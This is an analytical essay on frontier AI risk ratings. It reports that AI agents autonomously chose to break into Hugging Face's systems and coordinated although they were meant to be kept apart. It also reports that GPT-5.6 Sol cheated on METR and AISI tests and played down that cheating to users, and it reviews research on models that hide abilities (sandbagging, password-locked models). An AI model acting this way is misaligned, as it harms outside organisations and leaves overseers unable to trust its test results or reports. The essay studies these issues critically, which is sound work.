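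OpenAI described what appear to be the same two flaws more mildly in the system card. According to the card, the database flaw lets read-only users change and delete data, and the phone flaw lets an app read other apps' data. Perhaps Irregular worked out the full effects only after OpenAI had written its summary. The difference matters because the zero-day condition depends partly on how severe a flaw is.

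In a third case, Sol noticed a bug fix that developers had added to a program's source code 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the fix concerned security and had a working exploit about four hours later. The fix reached users in a release several days after that. Until then, nobody running the released version was protected, although the bug was not strictly a zero-day because the developers knew about it.

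Sol solved 7 of Irregular's 11 longer attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was only 28%, about three points above GPT-5.5's. It solved all 22 shorter medium and hard challenges at least once. It was weakest at evading detection, succeeding in 56% of attempts. Irregular concluded that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets and was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. It did worse when a task required a quick decision or consistent reasoning over a long period.

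AISI's results showed a larger improvement. Sol finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. Sol did not finish Doing Life, the range with more security measures, but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded, much as it had for GPT-5.5, that Sol could attack at least small, poorly protected networks once inside. It cautioned that its ranges are simpler and smaller than real company networks.

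None of these tests required Sol to attack a hardened organization from start to finish. FrontierCyber and VulnLMP had hardened targets, but each challenge involved only one product. The Last Ones covered a whole operation, but the network had no active defenders, and Sol usually succeeded. OpenAI's statement that Sol had been unable to carry out such attacks "in testing" was accurate, but nobody had really tested whether it could.

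### The zero-day condition

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion involved at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI agrees that no human directed the models to carry it out. The models therefore wrote working zero-day exploits on their own. The dispute is about the rest of the condition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

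Security teams commonly grade flaws as low, medium, high or critical, a label separate from OpenAI's threshold, depending on how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they allow. OpenAI's phrase "all severity levels" probably means that a model must be able to exploit flaws of any grade, up to the most severe. OpenAI's argument about Sol fits this reading, because it treated Sol's failure to write exploits of critical severity as enough to rule out the condition. Read literally, the phrase would require an exploit at every grade and so exclude a model that wrote only devastating ones, which OpenAI can hardly have meant.

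Even on that reading, it is unclear how severe the worst exploit has to be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, believes the models reached Critical, but he suggested that a model might have to demonstrate something like kernel-level access, meaning deep control over a computer's operating system (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The framework's wording does not settle whether the flaws in the Hugging Face case were severe enough.

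The word "many" is also a problem for the claim. The models exploited unknown flaws in two organizations' systems, which is not obviously many. But OpenAI's expert tests of Astra, which it did rate Critical, used one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Either two systems count as "many", or OpenAI inferred that a model able to break those two could break others. The same inference might apply to the Hugging Face case, but its targets were less formidable, because most company software has not had the years of attention from expert attackers and defenders that a major browser has.

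The intrusion therefore does not clearly meet the zero-day condition. But it shows that the internal model could find and exploit unknown flaws in systems it had never seen. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in its first statement that models could now do this without access to source code, which Sol had in VulnLMP.

### The novel-attack condition

The critics have a better case on the novel-attack condition, which does not require "many" targets or "all severity levels". One well-documented attack that uses a novel strategy against a hardened target could be good evidence that a model meets the condition.

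Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, told Nolan that it "looks awfully like" the internal model met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold supported the same conclusion, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and tried different ways to get in. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works. All three belong to groups that press AI companies for more caution, and they spoke four days after OpenAI's disclosure, when few details were public.

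OpenAI's technical report of August 26 strengthened the argument based on the word "hardened". It said the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The sentence comes from a list of lessons for security teams and is not a finding about classification, so OpenAI may have used the word loosely, but the threshold uses the same word. Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face also had active defenders. Its security team and its own AI agents eventually detected and stopped the activity.

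OpenAI's framework gives little indication of what else "hardened" could mean. Its High threshold mentions "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold mentions "hardened" ones, so the two must differ, but only the word "reasonably" indicates how. The fact that the models got in doesn't show that Hugging Face was only reasonably hardened, because if a successful intrusion proved that a target was not hardened, no model could ever meet the Critical condition.

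It is less clear whether the models' strategy was "novel". OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and its attack paths novel. But in the technical report, OpenAI also compared the agents' behavior to coordinated attacks by human groups, and wrote that such collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The models did find a novel strategy if that means a new combination of steps that works against a particular target. If it means a kind of attack that security experts have not seen before, the coordination among many agents may be new, but it is doubtful that the rest is.

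The condition also describes a model that has "only a high level desired goal". OpenAI had asked these models to exploit particular programs in a test, and they chose on their own to attack Hugging Face, an outside target. This arguably required more than the condition does, since a model that can choose a target and plan the attack could presumably also plan an attack on a target someone named. It is less clear how reliably it would do so on request.

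There is a strong but not conclusive case that many copies of the internal model, working together, met the novel-attack condition. The intrusion also casts doubt on the inference OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. An attacker can get into a company without breaking anything as difficult as a major browser, because a company runs many programs and a combination of modest weaknesses may be enough. OpenAI warns in its technical report that people may miss such paths when they assess each weakness separately, and VulnLMP largely tests one piece of software at a time.

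### Whether benchmarks had predicted the intrusion

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that the models' hacking ability should not have surprised anyone. Several independent benchmarks, including AISI's ranges and Irregular's tests, had already shown that the best models could find flaws in real software and combine exploits to take over realistic systems. Sol and Anthropic's Mythos were both far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI considered the models' decision to attack another company a separate and very important aspect of the incident.

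AISI had seen something similar on a small scale. After someone accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model tried to get into the systems that ran the test and set off a security alert.

Epoch AI's argument is persuasive within its limits, but it was written after the event and addressed whether models could carry out such an intrusion at all. The benchmarks gave little reason to expect a reliable attacker, since Sol failed about 90% of FrontierCyber challenges and averaged 28% on Irregular's long scenarios. But they did suggest that many attempts would produce an occasional success, and an attacker may need only one. The results Epoch AI cited were also for Sol and Mythos, whereas OpenAI later reported that the internal model had done most of the work.

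Epoch AI's argument does not directly support a Critical rating either, because its article did not discuss the threshold. Someone who thinks High is the right rating could accept the whole article and conclude that High covers attacks like this one. But that conclusion would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, in its summary of its own tests, that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. If the benchmark results in the card already suggested that an event like this could happen, OpenAI drew too reassuring a conclusion from them.

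### The internal model, the shared work and the missing safeguards

OpenAI has not answered the Critical claim directly, but its accounts of the incident contain several points in defense of Sol's rating.

Sol played a small part in the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Some agents running Sol repeated an attack that agents running the internal model had already worked out, which takes some skill but much less than devising the attack. Some copied a limited amount of private data, and one tried to extend its access and failed.

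This point about capability is a good defense of Sol's rating, because a different model meeting the novel-attack condition does not mean that Sol met it. It does not defend the internal model, which is the one Calvin had in mind.

It is unclear how much the two models differ. In July, OpenAI called the internal model "even more capable" than Sol. In August, it said that the model was comparable to Sol in scale and that it had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration among agents. If that training accounts for most of the difference, the internal model shows roughly what a model like Sol could do with further training. But OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to show that the training is the main difference.

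Second, many agents shared what they found. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. OpenAI also wrote that pooling their work took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

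Sharing can make an enormous difference, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an attack requires five separate discoveries, and an agent has a 5% chance of making each one. The chance that one agent makes all five is 0.05^5, or about one in three million. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still only about 0.02%. But if they form five teams of 140, each looking for one discovery, and share the results, the chance that the group makes all five is

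(1 − 0.95^140)^5 ≈ 99.6%.

Unlike in this example, real discoveries are not independent, and agents duplicate work and get in each other's way, as these did. But the example shows why a model can repeatedly fail tests when each attempt starts from nothing, and still succeed as part of a group.

This point also concerns capability, but it does not help OpenAI's case much. As with XBOW's agent, what a model can do in a better scaffold counts toward the threshold. A shared message board is in effect another scaffold, and an attacker could set one up deliberately. OpenAI also trains its models to divide work among several agents and provides a tool for doing so, and VulnLMP itself pursues many leads in parallel. However, the ability may depend on running hundreds of agents with very large token budgets. According to OpenAI, some of the agents could use far more tokens than its public products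 allow. That limits who could afford such an attack and is a reason not to assume that a single agent could do the same.

OpenAI also says the models were running without its production safeguards. The test had no classifiers to block dangerous requests and did not use the instructions and monitoring that customers' agents have. In later experiments with the same test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. It also believes, based on tests after the incident, that its production safeguards would have prevented it.

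Customers never had access to the version of Sol in the test. That is relevant to whether Sol was safe to release, but not to its capability, which OpenAI deliberately tests without safeguards.

The lack of production safeguards in the internal test may even count against OpenAI if the model was Critical. The framework requires safeguards during development for models at that level, "irrespective of deployment plans", so OpenAI would have failed to meet the standard even though it never planned to release the model.

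### What OpenAI has decided since

When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical threshold, OpenAI did not answer and said it was conducting a thorough review. On July 28, it added that after completing the review, it would go over the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI has kept Sol's High rating. It gave an updated version the same rating on August 6, and the next day wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High "rather than Critical". OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it took the intrusion into account, if it did. It cited only capability test results to explain the updated model's rating.

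OpenAI has not announced a classification for the internal model. On August 18, it discussed the intrusion and the possibility that Astra was Critical as separate developments. On September 1, it described Astra as the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it had not given that rating to either model in the Hugging Face incident. It may have rated the internal model High, or it may never have formally classified it.

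By then the label mattered somewhat less in practice for that model. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it by July 25 and locked away its weights, so it had done much of what the Critical label requires without applying the label. But a formal decision would still set a useful precedent, because outsiders would learn whether an intrusion like this one is enough for a model to be labeled Critical.

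The main outside investigation sought to understand how the agents reasoned and cooperated, and did not assess either model against the threshold. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Irregular's later results for Sol, which solved no Elite challenges, are consistent with a High rating, but they concern single products and do not settle whether Sol meets the novel-attack condition.

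OpenAI and its critics had disagreed about how to read the framework before. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires for some High models. OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when high cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said the model had not shown. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin thought OpenAI was treating clear wording as ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

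After the intrusion, Johnston returned to this point and argued that a model able to work on its own for days clearly has long-range autonomy. That seems right, at least for the internal model. If so, even if the model was only High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards against misaligned behavior wherever it used the model internally on a large scale. Whether only a few employees using a research model counts as large-scale use is again a matter of interpretation.

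More testing can't resolve this kind of disagreement. Another hundred runs of VulnLMP would give a better estimate of how often Sol can write a complete exploit, but wouldn't define how many systems count as "many" or what makes a strategy "novel". OpenAI wrote those words and also decides whether a model meets them, so it can choose an interpretation after seeing the evidence. Asking how the threshold works, as Wildeford did, is therefore more useful than offering another opinion about whether the models crossed it.

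## GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: how grading changes the result

Both sides in the Hugging Face dispute mostly agreed on what the models had done, but in AI self-improvement, the third domain OpenAI tracks, it was unclear how well GPT-5.6 Sol had performed. METR tested Sol in June 2026 and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The same attempts gave an estimate of more than 270 hours when METR used a different rule for scoring those in which the model had cheated.

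### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, and it relies on estimates for the rest.

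The model then makes about six separate attempts at each task, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

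With β at 0.6 and a horizon of 12 hours, for example, a model would succeed half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. METR found similar figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are averages, and results can differ widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

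The fit is least reliable for the strongest models. METR's suite has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people.

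### Three ways to count an attempt that cheated

METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests its program would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

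METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also published results for two alternatives. The last column below is a rough calculation from METR's formula. It assumes β = 0.6 in all three cases, although the real fits would have different slopes.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 45% |
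| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 71% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 84% |

The longest horizon is about 24 times the shortest, but the success rate on a 16-hour task doesn't even double. Rearranging the formula shows why:

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Small changes in the results for the longest tasks produce very large changes in the horizon, because *p* / (1 − *p*) grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%, and the exponent (about 1.7 here) magnifies it. A model that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. If it succeeds on 80% of them, the horizon is about 160 hours, and at 90% it is about 620.

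Only a few tasks are that long. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. Sol scores zero on them under METR's usual rule and up to 100% under the most generous one.

The 270-hour figure is also an extrapolation to at least nine times the length of the longest task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that METR's assumption about how difficulty rises with human time holds fairly well outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes. But nobody can check it beyond 30 hours with these tasks. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which mainly shows that the data don't provide a useful upper limit.

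METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Each depends on a different assumption about what Sol would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as successes assumes that Sol would have solved those tasks honestly. Copying a hidden answer does not show that Sol could have worked it out, though in some cases it may have been able to. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the honest attempts are representative of the rest, which is doubtful if Sol cheats more on tasks it finds hard.

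Marking attempts that involved cheating as failures is the best rule for judging whether someone could rely on Sol to do the work as specified. It probably understates what Sol could do if it couldn't cheat, since it may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved. But any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, so the 11.3-hour estimate is not quite a lower bound. According to OpenAI's summary of AISI's tests, Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. It also played down cheating in its messages to users while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning, which should have made such cases easier to catch.

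Rerunning the same tasks with the loopholes closed would show how often Sol had cheated on tasks it could have completed legitimately. Changing the instructions might also reduce cheating, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Cheating rates also differ between tests. AISI recorded Sol trying to cheat in 12% of its attempts at AISI's cyber tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

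Cheating reveals more about capability in some domains than in others. Breaking out of a test environment takes some hacking skill, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, so evaluators of cyber capability have reason to take it seriously. But in AI research, a program that passes only because the model found the hidden tests has no practical use.

A model that cheats less would be easier to measure, unless it had only become better at hiding its cheating. METR was somewhat reassured by how visible Sol's cheating was, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far less bad behavior. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) has since covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

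### The weight of the figure in OpenAI's rating

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in AI self-improvement. Under its framework, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, roughly as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it can, in essence, fully automate AI research. The framework does not define either threshold in hours.

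The time horizon seems to have had almost no influence. OpenAI left all three estimates out of its summary of METR's work and reported only that METR did not consider the measurement robust. This fairly described METR's view, but readers of the system card could not tell that one estimate was far higher than any earlier model's.

METR also assessed Sol without relying on the time horizon. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It therefore concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold. It did not say whether Sol met the High threshold, which OpenAI's rating depended on.

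The outside assessment supports a weaker claim than OpenAI made and depends partly on OpenAI's own evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

OpenAI's evidence for the rating came mainly from five tests of its own:

- In a debugging test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but still solved only some of the problems, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days.
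- Sol did well at optimizing low-level code for OpenAI's hardware.
- It also improved substantially on GPT-5.5 at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI pointed out that this does not show that Sol could run a full-scale training project.
- When Sol had to improve an existing model through further training, it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies.
- The last test used 72 machine-learning competition problems.

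The five test results are more relevant to the High classification than a time horizon on general software tasks is. They show that Sol is useful for some parts of a research engineer's job and unreliable at others. But High depends on how much researchers benefit, and none of the tests measures how much faster a researcher works with Sol. A trustworthy horizon of 270 hours would have been a strong reason to reconsider the classification, because a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an engineer nearly seven weeks would be hard to rate below a mid-career assistant.

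METR has since extended its measurements, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. This suggests that even an accurate horizon on automatically scored tasks would overstate how much of a researcher's work a model can do.

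### Grading choices in the same system card

Several other scores in the GPT-5.6 system card depend on decisions about what counts as success.

ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, gives no partial credit. A model that gains the ability to read and change a program's memory at will, but never runs its own code, scores the same as one that does nothing. This lowers the measured capability, as does a rule that an AI judge must confirm the exploit used the intended flaw. The judge is meant to catch shortcuts, but it also rejects working exploits of other flaws, which would still be useful to an attacker.

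Unlike ExploitGym, ExploitBench gives partial credit. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards up to 16 flags for each, for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands. A model that earned 12 flags on every flaw but never completed an exploit would score 75%, compared with zero under ExploitGym's rule. Partial credit therefore inflates the score if readers take it as the share of flaws the model can fully exploit.

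OpenAI's way of combining attempts also raises the ExploitBench score. The model tries each flaw five times and gets credit for every flag it earns in any attempt. If it has a 20% chance of earning a particular flag on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of getting credit for it (1 − 0.8^5). It can get credit for all 16 flags without earning them all in one attempt. If OpenAI scored Astra the same way, Astra's 100% on this benchmark does not mean that it succeeded in every attempt.

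OpenAI's Critical threshold requires functional exploits, so the benchmark without partial credit matches that threshold more closely. The benchmark with partial credit gives earlier warning, because a model that reliably gets three quarters of the way may need only a better scaffold to finish.

For this release, OpenAI also retired OPQA, an older self-improvement test based on research problems that had delayed its own projects. OpenAI reviewed the test and found that some of the problems were impossible for models to solve under the test conditions. If a quarter of a test is impossible, a perfect model scores 75%, and an evaluator may mistake the fault in the test for a limit of the model. OpenAI had used OPQA to assess earlier models, so part of its evidence that they were below High was biased toward that conclusion. It did not publish the number of faulty problems or corrected scores.

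The effect of the missing tasks in CVE-Bench is harder to predict. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 web-hacking tasks because it had trouble getting the others to work on its systems. Leaving out those six raised the score if they were harder than average and lowered it if they were easier. A model that scored 80% on the 34 tasks would score between 68% and 83% on all 40, depending on how many of the missing six it solved.

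Two other decisions lowered the CVE-Bench score. OpenAI withheld the applications' source code, which a real attacker can often get, and, to measure consistency, it reported the chance of success in a single attempt.

Three choices lower the score in the test of improving an existing model. An AI judge gives zero to any attempt that cheats, for instance by training on the exam questions. This is METR's usual rule, and here too it tends to understate what a model could do honestly. The scale stops at the score of a reference model, so a better result earns no extra credit. OpenAI also halved the time limit, from ten hours to five.

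### What happened when METR repaired its tasks

METR's correction of its own test suite shows how much task quality can matter. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated 53, which together made up 40% of the original suite. It also added 73 new tasks. The removed and updated tasks generally had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had errors in their scoring programs. For some tasks, METR changed only its estimate of how long a person would need.

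The estimates for individual models moved in both directions:

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

These changes reflect more than the repairs. METR moved to new testing software at the same time, the new tasks may differ in difficulty from the old ones, and results vary from run to run. METR's side experiments, which separate some of these effects, suggest that changing the tasks can affect one model much more than another. On the new software, o3's horizon rose by about half, from 78 minutes with the old tasks to 119 with the new set, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's fell slightly, from 59 to 57. METR didn't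 publish a comparison that would separate the effect of the repaired tasks from that of the added ones.

About five weeks later, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The old method penalized steep curves, which made every model's success rate seem to fall more gradually with task length than it did. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the error made their horizons too long. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

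The same effect means that passing more tasks can lower a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed all of them, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without failures on easy tasks. If broken tasks or faulty graders had caused those failures, fixing those tasks or graders would have reduced the model's published horizon by a quarter.

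## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capability

METR's repairs made its tasks and grading more reliable, but a model can still fail a well-designed task it is able to do if nobody has found a prompt that brings out the ability. Evaluators can look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, either on examples of good answers or with rewards for success.

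Prompting tries to steer a model within one conversation without changing its weights, and it can fail to bring out an ability for unexpected reasons. For instance, some language models have given worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated, although they could give better ones. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can make the better answers the default. It can also teach the model something new, in which case a higher score doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

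In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) treat a model as having an ability if a reasonable prompt could bring it out. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability the test is meant to measure.

Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters less when the weights are public, because anyone can download and fine-tune the model, and the risk depends on what it can do afterward. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that developers can't recall released weights and that fine-tuning can get past the built-in safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), several developers, including Meta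 with Llama 4 Maverick, have released a model's full weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some closed models, but only through the companies' own services.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can't normally tell whether fine-tuning has brought out everything a model can do, because they have nothing to compare the result with. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by deliberately hiding abilities, training models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed the full ability, which the researchers then tried to recover without the password.

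Greenblatt and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three, which need long answers, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that this is because a whole written answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize.

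Recovery was sometimes incomplete. On the task of explaining mistakes, the model never scored as well as it did with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the example explanations well. Poor examples also limited recovery more generally. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability.

In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions that such tests support. If a new model is better at a task than the person or model that supplied the examples, fine-tuning may not bring out all of the difference.

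Evaluators without good examples can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognize a correct answer. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but only when the locked model already got some answers right. The method did worse on math, where the locked model imitated a very weak model, and it failed completely when the locked model had learned to produce random text.

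If a model gets one answer in 10,000 right, a round of 640 answers has only about a 6% chance (1 − 0.9999^640) of containing even one correct answer to learn from. Complex cyberattacks and long research projects are likely to present the same problem, since a model that hides its ability may never succeed at them by accident.

A lock added by fine-tuning might also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on a toy task. Models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still not many. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock designed to be harder to undo, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it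 recovered part of the hidden ability without further training.

### An audit of five models

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden capabilities, but a real evaluator does not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which one team prepared five models, two of them with hidden capabilities, and a team of auditors had to identify those two.

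Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a wide range of tasks unless it received a password. Oak hid only its skill at InterCode-CTF, the hacking tasks that Palisade had rerun in 2024. Its password was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools. The other three models hid no capabilities but had misleading quirks. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was an ordinary small model padded to look larger.

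The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. Their estimates of the probability that each model was concealing something changed as follows:

| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hiding many abilities | 25% | 96% |
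| Oak | Hiding CTF skill | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so flipping a coin would have done slightly better on average. (The extreme percentages partly reflect the rules, which gave credit only for estimates of at least 90% for a concealing model and at most 50% for an honest one.)

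Prompting was what misled the auditors most in the first phase. They expected a concealing model to improve more than an honest one when they found the right prompt, but honest models also improved for no obvious reason, sometimes in response to unrelated text. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. The auditors ended the phase confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

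Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct example, written by a stronger model, revealed its hidden capability. Its scores rose above those it achieved with the password. The auditors ran out of time to try this with Oak on the CTF tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the fine-tuning must have done more than undo the lock. Honest models gained from fine-tuning too. One of them, Baobab, improved by 10 points on hard science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. Most of the models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. The auditors also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement, which would make some gains look bigger than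 they were.

These false alarms are a serious problem for someone trying to catch a deceptive model, but a smaller one for a developer assigning a safety classification. If one example makes an honest model 10 points better at a dangerous task, an attacker with the weights can get the same improvement, and the rating should reflect that. The exception is a case like tic-tac-toe, where the model has only memorized the answer to the test. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers fine-tune on the evaluation tasks to remove any concealment, because removing it is easier than detecting it.

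Fine-tuning can require a correct example of the task itself to reveal a hidden capability. When the auditors trained Cedar on a science question, its capture-the-flag (CTF) score rose by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training a model in one area usually unlocked its abilities in others. Oak's result suggests that this may fail when a model hides one narrow skill, and a developer testing for a dangerous ability may have no safe or correct example to train on.

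Training the models not to refuse didn't help either. Their refusals fell almost to zero, but their scores mostly fell too. This was surprising because in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and others had recovered hidden abilities from password-locked models both this way and with a few correct examples. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used anti-refusal training that was closer to the tasks being tested. A developer therefore can't assume that testing a "low-refusal" version of a model will reveal everything it can do.

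Both sets of experiments may make fine-tuning look more effective than it would be against a model that deliberately conceals its abilities. Such a model might perform well on the training examples but still hide its abilities elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues also used only tasks with clear answers, and their two concealing models came from the same original model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

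OpenAI faced this question when it prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepted that a rigorous test of an open-weight model should include the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify it. The unmodified model scored below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High in every domain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could modify the model to reach any of them.

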